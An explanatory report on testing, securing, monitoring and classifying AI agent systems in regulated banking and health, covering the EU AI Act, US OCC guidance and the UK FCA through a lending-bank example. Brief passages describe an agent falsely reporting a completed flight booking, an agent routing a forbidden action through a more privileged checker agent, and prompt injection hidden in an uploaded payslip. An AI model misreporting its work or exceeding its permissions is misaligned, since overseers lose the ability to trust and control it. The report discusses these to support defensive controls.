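# Testing, securing, monitoring and explaining the components of AI agent systems in regulated deployments

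## What are the parts of an agent system, and what makes a deployment regulated?

An agent system is an AI model joined to other components so that it can plan, use tools and act over several steps. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can answer a question or summarise a file. Once software connects it to databases, email accounts or payment services, it can look things up, change records and send messages, sometimes with no person involved between the first and last steps. Banks, insurers and hospitals tend to build these systems gradually, by adding components to a model they already use.

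Such organisations have long had duties to test, record and explain what they do. Supervisors developed many of those duties with a single statistical model in mind, whereas an agent system has parts that change at different times and often come from different suppliers. A firm that adds a part therefore has to know whether its duties attach to the component, the whole system or the use. If they attach to the component, the firm only has to test the new part. If they attach to the system, it has to reassess the whole system after every addition. If they attach to the use, a firm might add ten parts to a drafting aid without taking on new duties, but take on many by adding one small part that lets the system refuse somebody a loan.

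### How a model becomes an agent

A language model cannot act until developers put software around it. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this software a harness and includes in it the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. The loop turns single answers into a course of action. Alenezi's *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes its steps. Software gathers the goal, the state of the work, the memory and the rules into one input. The model proposes a next step, and the software checks it against the rules. If the proposal is a tool call, a separate program runs it and writes the result into the record. The loop then repeats until the model gives a final answer or a step limit ends the run (one complete execution of a task). The model has no direct access to a database, for example, but writes a request that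 other software carries out or refuses.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a paper on a global bank's trial of ten agent platforms, describes the same loop in standard notation. The action at step t is aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ), where o is what the system has just observed, m is its memory, θ is the trained model and π is the rule that turns these into an action. Memory then updates as mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ). A tool call also moves the outside world from state sₜ to a new state that depends partly on chance: sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ). A bank can therefore leave θ as its reviewers approved it and still get different actions, because a new document source changes o and a memory store changes m.

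Anthropic similarly says that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, so an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a tool with too many permissions.

### A bank adds six parts

A bank might begin with the model alone. The model receives a loan application with its payslips and bank statements, and writes a one-page summary for a credit officer. It can leave out a debt or invent an income, but the officer has the original file and the summary goes only to the officer.

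The bank first adds document retrieval, a component that receives a query, searches a store of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's input. The fault is often in the store. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a system that the software company Cyber Sierra built to fill in compliance questionnaires for a large financial institution in Hong Kong. Early on, the system answered wrongly when its knowledge base held several versions of the same document, some of them expired, a fault that tests of the model alone would have missed. The developers left the agent unchanged and reorganised the documents, attaching version and expiry data so that only current ones reached the agent.

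The next part is the planner, which takes a goal, such as preparing an application for a decision, and produces an ordered list of steps. It is often not a separate program, because developers usually train the model itself to plan. IMDA lists the ways a plan can go wrong: it cannot achieve the task, it contradicts what the user meant, or it drifts from an earlier plan.

A system with a planner also needs an orchestrator, the software or agent that passes work between components and decides which runs next. It receives the plan and the results so far, and produces the next call. Alenezi describes the orchestrator as a single point of failure, and gives the example of a worker component that fails without reporting it, so the orchestrator carries on as though the work were complete. In the bank, an income check that never ran could then look the same in the finished file as one the applicant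 passed.

The third addition is a lookup at a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. It is the system's first tool interface, the connection through which a model reads from or acts on another system. The interface receives a structured request (name, address, date of birth) and returns a credit report. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends dividing this work among a planner that proposes the action, a router that picks the tool and fills in the details, and an execution layer that checks permissions before anything runs, so that a malformed request fails before it reaches the bureau. These steps don't catch a well-formed request about the wrong person. The lookup also sends personal data outside the bank. In Britain and the United States, a full credit search leaves a mark on the applicant's file, so a tool that the bank lists as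 read-only may still change something for the customer.

Memory, the fourth part, stores notes from each run for use in later ones. Nowaczyk separates working memory, which lasts for one task, from longer-lived stores of past cases and general facts, and warns of dangerous "near matches", past cases that resemble the present one but arose under different conditions. If the system stores a note that taxi drivers overstate their income, that note could affect every later application from a taxi driver. Two identical applications a month apart might then be treated differently although nobody at the bank changed anything. This is one form of behavioural drift, a change in a deployed system's behaviour that nobody decided on or approved.

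With the first four parts, the system prepares material and the officer acts on it. The fifth part is a tool that takes a name, an outcome and a text, and sends the applicant a decision letter. If the letter is wrong, the bank can apologise but cannot unsend it. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine the size of a risk. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the firm.

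The bank in the study by Ali and colleagues uses roughly the same definition of agentic AI. A system must autonomously formulate and execute a sequence of actions, and those actions must invoke other systems and change their state. By that definition, the lending system with retrieval, a planner and memory is still an assistant, though the credit search is arguable. The letter tool, probably the simplest software of the six, makes it an agent if it runs without the officer pressing a button.

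Last, the bank adds a second agent to check the first. It receives the draft decision and the evidence, then approves the draft or objects to it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, reports that having a separate model instance screen requests tends to work better than having one model call both answer and screen, though it gives no figures. Separate agents can also hold separate, narrower permissions. However, Alenezi lists two faults that can occur only when there are at least two agents. One agent may make something up and the other accept it without question, or an agent that lacks permission for an action may get it done by proposing it to a more privileged one. For example, if only the checker can send letters but it approves drafts without scrutiny, the drafter can in effect send letters too.

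The bank's project plan shows six additions, but the finished system will also have an orchestrator, which arrived with the planner, and a guardrail, a component that checks or blocks inputs, outputs or actions against set rules. A bank that compiles its inventory from the project budget could miss both. Here the guardrail might block any refusal letter that lacks an officer's recorded approval. It receives a proposed action and passes or blocks it, and it can get either decision wrong. If it wrongly blocks an approval, a customer has to wait for money. For higher-risk actions, IMDA favours putting such rules into the software around the tool, because written instructions to the model are easier to bypass. It accepts that some harms, such as offensive content, are too varied for fixed rules and may need another model to detect them.

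### Fixed steps and chosen steps

The same parts can make either a workflow or an agent. Anthropic defined a workflow in 2024 as a system in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer wrote in advance, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and tool use. If the lending system is built as a workflow, it always retrieves the policy, queries the bureau, summarises, drafts and checks, in that order. An agent might query the bureau first, skip retrieval because its memory seems to hold the policy already, or ask the applicant for another payslip.

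Most of the enterprise deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were workflows with agentic steps, in which the order was fixed but the model used judgement within some steps. They advise firms to look for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. This is one institution's view, but Anthropic gave similar advice, recommending workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the steps. Better models have since moved that boundary, and Anthropic now cautions that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which go stale as models improve. However capable the model, a fixed path still has an advantage for a regulated firm because a reviewer can read it before it runs. Some designs fall in between. In ReWOO, which Nowaczyk describes, the model drafts its entire plan before any tool runs, so a supervisor can approve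 the plan first.

Workflows and agents differ in autonomy. IMDA treats autonomy separately from action-space, the range of things a system can do given its tools and permissions, and both matter. A fixed workflow that posts refusal letters has little autonomy but can still do a good deal. An agent that freely chooses what to read in the bank's policy library, but cannot write anything, has a small action-space despite its autonomy.

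In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", its current term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that risk classification may be based on potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

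### Use, licence and data

A deployment can become regulated in any of three ways. One is by use, since some uses are regulated no matter who the user is. The high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act include assessing a person's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, and the Act places duties on both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it professionally. A furniture chain that uses an agent system to rank job applicants is therefore covered, even if it holds no financial or medical licence. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment can also count as a medical device.

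A licence, by contrast, brings the whole firm under supervision. The OCC framework covers customer service, fraud detection and ordinary operations as well as credit decisions, so an examiner may also ask about a bank's internal tools. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it indicates what examiners may want to see.

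Finally, a deployment can be regulated because of the data it handles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data in almost any industry. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers patient records held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. An assistant that only books appointments at a clinic can fall under HIPAA because it reads patient records.

All three routes bring the lending system under regulation, though perhaps not at the same time. The licence and the data do so from the first summary, but it is harder to say when the use does. The system is clearly taking part in credit decisions once the letter tool works unattended. But an officer who reads sixty summaries a day and opens few of the files behind them was already deciding largely on the model's output, well before the bank added anything to the system.

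### Testing, validation, monitoring, security review and explanation

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and comparing what happened with what should have happened. Developers are the first to need it, and supervisors may ask for the evidence. For agents, IMDA recommends testing whether the system completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and copes with errors. It also advises repeating each test, since the same input can produce different behaviour. Testers should check the state of the world afterwards. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking when the database may hold no reservation. The bank should likewise check its outgoing mail records and disregard the agent's closing message.

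Validation is a judgement, by people independent of the builders, that a system is fit for its intended purpose. In banks it is part of model risk management, the practice of keeping an inventory of quantitative models and validating, challenging and monitoring them. Bank supervisors ask for validation, but it is not yet clear what they want for agent systems. The principles in the OCC's 2026 guidance on model risk do not apply to generative or agentic models, though the OCC (2026) said when issuing it that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of both. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the November framework, certain model-risk principles "may be instructive" for agents, which leaves validators considerable discretion.

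Monitoring means watching a live system for faults, misuse and drift. It relies on traces, the ordered records of each run's model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and approvals. Both the bank's managers and its supervisors ask for monitoring, and averages are not enough for either. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC framework also has monitoring cover rare events that could cause material harm.

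In a security review, the bank's security staff look for ways someone could use the system to harm the bank or its customers. Supervisors and business partners may ask to see the results. Much of the work concerns connections. For example, an applicant could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded payslip, a technique called prompt injection, and the damage would depend on which tools the model can reach. The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires.

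An explanation is an account of why an outcome came about, in terms the recipient can use. Auditors ask for one when they reconstruct a case, and supervisors ask for one when they examine a bank's controls. US law also entitles applicants to the specific reasons a lender refused them. A refused applicant will want to know which facts about her counted, which a diagram of eight components does not show.

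## What does the EU AI Act require of an agent system and its parts?

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has no legal category for agents. It regulates AI systems according to their intended use and separately regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many tasks and that other companies build on. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains such a model and also counts as a system, because it usually has some form of interface. Both sets of rules therefore apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

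### Two regulated objects and two companies

If the lending bank licenses its model from a developer, the developer is responsible for the model and must document it, respect copyright when training it and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it poses systemic risk, so the rules for a model depend partly on what people can build with it.

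The bank is responsible for the system it builds around the model, because the Act treats a company that builds a system for its own use, under its own name, as the provider. The bank is therefore both provider and deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal mapping for companies that provide agents, advises them to obtain the model developer's documentation and include the model's known limitations in their own risk assessment. It adds that their duty extends to risks the developer never disclosed. The bank would also become a provider of the model itself only if it retrained the model heavily. The Commission's non-binding threshold is retraining that uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

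One product may also contain several systems. Nannini and colleagues describe an orchestrator that hands work to three specialist agents, for retrieval, code and email. This could be one AI system if the specialists are only internal parts, or four if they are also marketed separately. If the lending bank writes its own checking agent, it probably has one system to assess, but if it buys an agent that a vendor also sells to other banks, there may be two systems, each with its own provider.

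### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before the deadline. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

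A system already in service before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that starts using a high-risk lending system in mid-2027 could therefore run it without these duties, but would become subject to them if it added a component in 2028 that significantly changed the system's design.

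In negotiations, the Parliament wanted to regulate AI in regulated products mainly through each product's own law. The final text made that change only for machinery. Medical-device software stays under the Act, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection and some of the Act's duties can be reduced. The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act for the first time, in a list of codes that show which technologies an independent assessment body is competent to check. The code creates no duties for companies that build or use agents.

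### When the summariser becomes a high-risk system

Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, so lending to companies falls outside it. "Intended" refers to the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. A provider that relies on the exception must record its reasoning before the system goes into use, and register the system in an EU database.

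The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret these rules but are not binding, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation goes beyond preparation, and a system that profiles people can never use the exception. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their economic situation or reliability.

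The first version of the lending system only copies incomes and debts into a summary, so it could probably use the exception. The system would lose the exception if the bank also had it rate the applicant's ability to repay as low, medium or high. That change takes one sentence in the model's instructions and adds no component. Annex III covers evaluating creditworthiness even if the officer still makes the final decision.

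Of the six additions, retrieval is the first that could easily have the same effect. With the bank's lending policy in its input, the model may write that an applicant meets the income rule and fails the debt rule, which is an evaluation. The planner changes the order of the work but not necessarily what the officer reads. The bureau lookup adds a score that another company calculated. Copying the score into the summary is still preparation, but weighing it against the payslips is not. Memory is harder to defend, because if a stored note about taxi drivers affects how the system describes the next taxi driver, the system is judging one person's reliability from other people's conduct, which looks like profiling. The checking agent evaluates by design, since it decides whether the evidence supports the draft decision.

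Adding the letter tool can turn the assistant into an agent, but it may not change the system's risk class. Sending a letter with the officer's decision does not involve evaluating the applicant. If the model chooses the outcome stated in the letter, it has already evaluated the applicant before calling the tool. The bank should therefore expect the system to become high-risk when retrieval is added, or at the latest when memory is added, before the system can send anything to a customer.

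A high-risk system stays high-risk when a part with an exempt purpose is added. Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud, but the law firm William Fry concludes from the draft guidelines that a creditworthiness system with built-in fraud detection remains high-risk. The fraud detector would be exempt if it were genuinely a separate system with its own intended purpose.

Nannini and colleagues say that an agent's risk class depends on its field of application, not its architecture. This is nearly right for a firm building a system for one job. An agent that ranks CVs is high-risk and an agent that summarises meetings is not, even if both run on the same model with the same loop. In the lending case, components mattered only because they changed what the system wrote about the applicant.

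The claim is weaker for general-purpose agent platforms. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding them, especially if the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding credit decisions in the terms of service will not help a vendor whose sales examples show loan files. A vendor that adds a credit-bureau connector to such a platform might therefore make its product high-risk before any bank has used it. Nannini and colleagues advise platform vendors either to block high-risk uses technically as well as in the contract, or to design for them.

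### Risk management, documentation and quality management

The architecture of a high-risk system largely determines how much work compliance takes. Articles 9, 11 and 17 deal most closely with the system's components. They bind the provider, so a hospital that buys a finished agent has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the agent.

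Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for the life of the system. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, adds any that later monitoring reveals, and chooses measures against them. It should remove risks through design where it can, control those it cannot remove, and inform the deployer about the rest, with training if necessary. It then has to judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A bank that has assessed retrieval, memory and the letter tool separately must still assess the whole system, because an expired policy document could affect a stored note that later leads to a wrong refusal.

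The provider must also set measures and thresholds, then test the system against them before it goes into use. For example, the bank might decide that the summary may omit a debt in at most one file in 500.

Nannini and colleagues interpret Article 9 as requiring an agent's provider to specify which actions need a person's confirmation, which can run without it, and when the system must escalate. They also warn that most engineering teams lack competence in fundamental rights. In lending, non-discrimination is the right most obviously at stake. For example, a stored note about taxi drivers would disadvantage any ethnic group whose members often drive taxis, even though the note mentions no ethnic group.

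Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes into use, and the provider has to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. The provider has to describe the architecture, including how the software components feed into one another, and how the system interacts with outside software. It has to name the pre-trained models and tools that came from other companies and explain how it integrated or modified them. The documentation also has to include design choices and the reasons for them, software versions, changes planned in advance, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. So if the bank adds memory, it has to describe the memory store and revise the entries for every part that reads from or writes to it. Suppliers hold much of the information about the model and the bureau connection, and the Act requires a written agreement with them about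 what they will provide. Since the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones may use a simplified form.

Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for controlling and verifying designs, for testing before, during and after development, for managing data and for handling modifications, and to set out who is accountable for each. Banks and insurers that comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law count as meeting Article 17, except for its requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A maker of medical software will usually have a quality system under ISO 13485, the international standard for medical devices, and can extend it to cover Article 17.

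The Act sets four further requirements for the system itself:

- Logging: the system must record events automatically while it runs.
- Oversight: people must be able to supervise it and intervene.
- Accuracy: its performance must be appropriate to its purpose.
- Cybersecurity: it must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use or performance.

The provider of an AI system that assesses creditworthiness checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

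### Starting from what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues worked from the Act, related EU laws, the Omnibus proposals and the January 2026 working drafts of the technical standards. They did not test any deployed systems. Most of the drafts were confidential, so their statements about them are inferred from what the Act would require any such standard to contain. They finished in April 2026, before the Omnibus passed, but the dates they expected were correct.

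They sort agents into nine categories by what the agents do and which outside systems they touch.

| Agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejections | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties |
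| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Sends outreach, generates posts | Transparency duties, including marking synthetic content |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency duties; more if it feeds high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Restarts and patches systems | High-risk in critical infrastructure |
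| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, manages scheduling | High-risk as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Drafts email, books travel | Transparency duties |

The healthcare entry is too broad. Nannini and colleagues call these agents high-risk "by definition", but an agent that only schedules appointments is not a medical device. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that whether an agent is high-risk depends on whether its intended purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device.

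Their main advice is to make a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. For each tool, the provider asks whether it processes personal data, works with a connected product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each yes can make another law apply. In the lending system, the bureau lookup processes personal data and operates in finance, a regulated sector. Its use in finance makes DORA apply, the EU's rules on the digital resilience of financial firms, which also cover those firms' technology suppliers.

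The paper puts this exercise at step 9 of a sequence that runs from 0 to 11, after classification at step 2, which is odd because it calls the exercise foundational. Smith, one of the co-authors, reverses the order in a short version also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*: "Inventory first, classify second." That is more sensible, since a firm can hardly classify an agent before it knows what the agent does. The lending case also shows a limit of the method. The line rating an applicant's ability to repay calls no tool and isn't sent outside the bank, so it could be missing from a list of external actions. The bank also needs to list what the system tells its own staff.

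### The harmonised standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers.

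Seven main standards are in preparation, on quality management, risk management, two parts of a trustworthiness framework, cybersecurity, data quality and bias. By January 2026 only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders comment on a full draft. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft had more than 400 requests for reconsideration under review. The standards bodies had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. In May, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) still described the standards as unfinished and due late in the year, and in July the European Parliament and Council cited the delay as grounds for postponing the law. These sources do not show whether the standards bodies met their target.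 A finished standard gives a provider no legal presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal of the EU.

The standards also depend on one another. The quality management standard, for example, relies on the risk management standard, so a bank gains little from adopting whichever is published first. ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard that many companies are already certified to, is not a substitute. Nannini and colleagues point out that it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people outside it.

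### Do the duties fit agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the policy organisation The Future Society, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, but they argue that several of its duties suit a different kind of system. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, equity and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The rules on data are written for a finite dataset that developers can prepare before launch, while an agent keeps taking in information as it works. They also object that the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires of some deployers, leaves out private employers and is done periodically, although agents need continuous monitoring.

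Some of these objections apply to the lending system more than others. The bank can check whether the system copied an income correctly and, eventually, whether a borrower repaid, although it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The impact assessment requirement does cover banks that evaluate creditworthiness. The objection about data is stronger. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and the note about taxi drivers is none of these, because the system wrote it after launch.

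Nannini and colleagues reply that the legislators deliberately left agents out and instead defined an AI system by what it does. The definition allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and for adaptation after deployment, so that the law would not need rewriting for every new design. On this view, other duties cover the taxi-driver note. The bank can foresee that stored notes will affect later assessments, so it must manage that risk under Article 9, and Article 15 explicitly mentions feedback loops.

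The reply is convincing about what the Act covers, but it gives the bank much less help with what to do, such as how many applications to test or how often to review the stored notes. Nannini and colleagues largely concede this. They find that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and that the draft standards leave out agents that delegate to other agents, memory that persists between sessions, and tools that an agent discovers while running. The draft standards therefore don't cover the bank's memory store, and may not cover its checking agent. The bank would have to devise and defend its own tests for these parts, even if it followed every finished standard.

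Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, continuous data collection and open-ended tasks, before the duties begin. Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's design but argue that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market without a way to trace how the agent's behaviour drifts.

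## What do regulators outside the European Union expect?

The lending bank would face different oversight in the United States, Britain or Singapore, where financial supervisors mostly apply duties that banks already have and publish guidance on how those duties might fit agents. Much of that guidance is not enforceable. US law on medical devices is stricter, because a company often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling software that diagnoses or treats patients.

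### Models and effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit scorecard fits the definition well because it uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default.

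Under SR 11-7, model risk could arise because the model was wrong or because staff used a sound model for something it did not suit, such as scoring self-employed people with a scorecard built on data from salaried people. The main protection was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and get changes made. It depended on reviewers being competent, having enough influence that developers could not ignore them, and having no incentive to approve a model too readily, such as a bonus tied to the launch date.

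Reviewers were to examine whether the model's design was sound, keep checking that it worked as intended, and compare its estimates with what later happened. The last check suits a scorecard, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. It is harder to apply to the lending system's one-page summary, because no later event shows whether the summary was right. A reviewer has to check the summary against the payslips instead.

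In SR 11-7, supervisors told banks in 2011 to consider the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, including dependencies among models and reliance on the same data or assumptions. In the lending system, for example, a checking agent that runs on the same language model as the drafting agent may share its weaknesses. Supervisors said little, however, about how to test models in combination.

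### What the April 2026 guidance left out

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), gives a narrower definition of a model, which must now be a "complex" quantitative method. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

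The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and products bought from vendors, but the OCC says failing to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism.

This scope includes only part of the lending system. The credit bureau's score comes from a statistical model, so the guidance covers it as a vendor product. The language model and the checking agent are out of scope because they are generative. The guardrail that blocks unapproved refusal letters is also out of scope, because it is a fixed rule. The bank could therefore validate the score thoroughly and still have no model-risk guidance on what the language model does with it. A validator might argue that misreading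 a sound score is a fault in how the bank uses the scoring model, which the guidance does cover, but the text doesn't settle this.

The agencies left agents out partly because the technology was changing quickly and detailed principles might have been out of date within a year. The OCC (2026) also presented the new guidance as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, was similarly cautious and warned against "premature" guidance. It did so even though it listed several areas where it was unclear how existing principles applied to agents, including liability, human oversight and explainability.

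*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure is weak evidence about bank agents, since there must have been few such lawsuits in 2021 and the count is not limited to banks.

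The agencies' argument is stronger for technical detail than for principles. Nobody could have written a lasting test procedure for agents in April 2026. But effective challenge, meaning review by informed and independent people, does not depend on the technology, and a bank needs it for an agent at least as much as for a scorecard. In May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the agencies' request for information on banks' use of AI as planned, and said the request might inform later expectations.

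### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which introduced its framework for examiners. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order and does not imply that the systems are smarter than people. The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance applies to other models.

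The OCC groups the framework's sixteen "components" under six pillars. These components are areas of control, such as privacy or testing, not parts of a software system. Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Areas of control |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
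| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit |

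Several of these areas apply directly to added parts. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document, before deployment and after any material change, what an agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can reach, and who or what is allowed to use it. The last item matters once the lending system has two agents, because the bank would have to decide whether the drafting agent can use the letter tool directly or only through the checker.

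The American framework extends data governance to data that the system creates, including outputs, logs and embeddings (the numerical versions of texts that many retrieval tools search). The stored note about taxi drivers is one example. The EU rules on training, validation and testing data did not clearly cover it, so the American framework fits agents better on this point, although it is not binding.

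For more consequential systems, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and carry on without it. The lending bank would check that officers can still process applications by hand after a year of relying on summaries. The same area covers outside agents that deal with the bank through its website or app.

### Consequences and transfer of agency

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, so that examiners can expect more control over some uses than others. The OCC's main principle is that control could increase with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. A use with serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation. Transfer of agency, roughly how much deciding or acting has moved from staff to software, also matters more than technical sophistication.

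Morrison Foerster lists more specific factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how well staff can explain it, the sensitivity of the data, the breadth of the system's permissions and its dependence on other systems. The first version of the lending system would rank fairly low on most of these, because an officer reads the summary and decides. Replacing its language model with a much more capable one might leave the tier unchanged. Letting the system send refusal letters on its own would probably raise the tier, because the software would then affect customers directly and nobody could recall the letters.

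The letter tool therefore matters more here than under the EU AI Act, where the lending system probably became high-risk earlier, when it gained retrieval or memory. A bank active in both places could have the same project cross the two thresholds months apart.

Complexity still matters under this principle. Dependence on other systems is one of the classification factors, and the OCC tells examiners to apply the framework in proportion to a use's complexity, consequences and autonomy. A chain of eight simple parts could therefore attract more attention than one sophisticated model that does the same job.

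The OCC's framework creates no enforceable duty. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it, even to assess themselves. An examiner cannot fault the lending bank merely for having no risk tiers. However, the OCC repeats in its bulletin that banks must operate safely and soundly and obey the law. A bank that gives an applicant the wrong reasons for a refusal can break US credit law whether or not it followed the framework.

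### Existing duties in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has also declined to write special rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the FCA's position as "No new AI rules", with existing rules applying. Those rules are binding, so the FCA's position is quite different from the OCC's.

The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the FCA can act against that person. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, neither the duty nor the regime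 will change after the Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance, but the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous systems.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out the regulator's expectations for AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. For example, if a vendor's orchestrator skipped an income check, the executive responsible for lending would still be accountable to the FCA. Firms also have to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls will manage those risks, both in real time and under stress.

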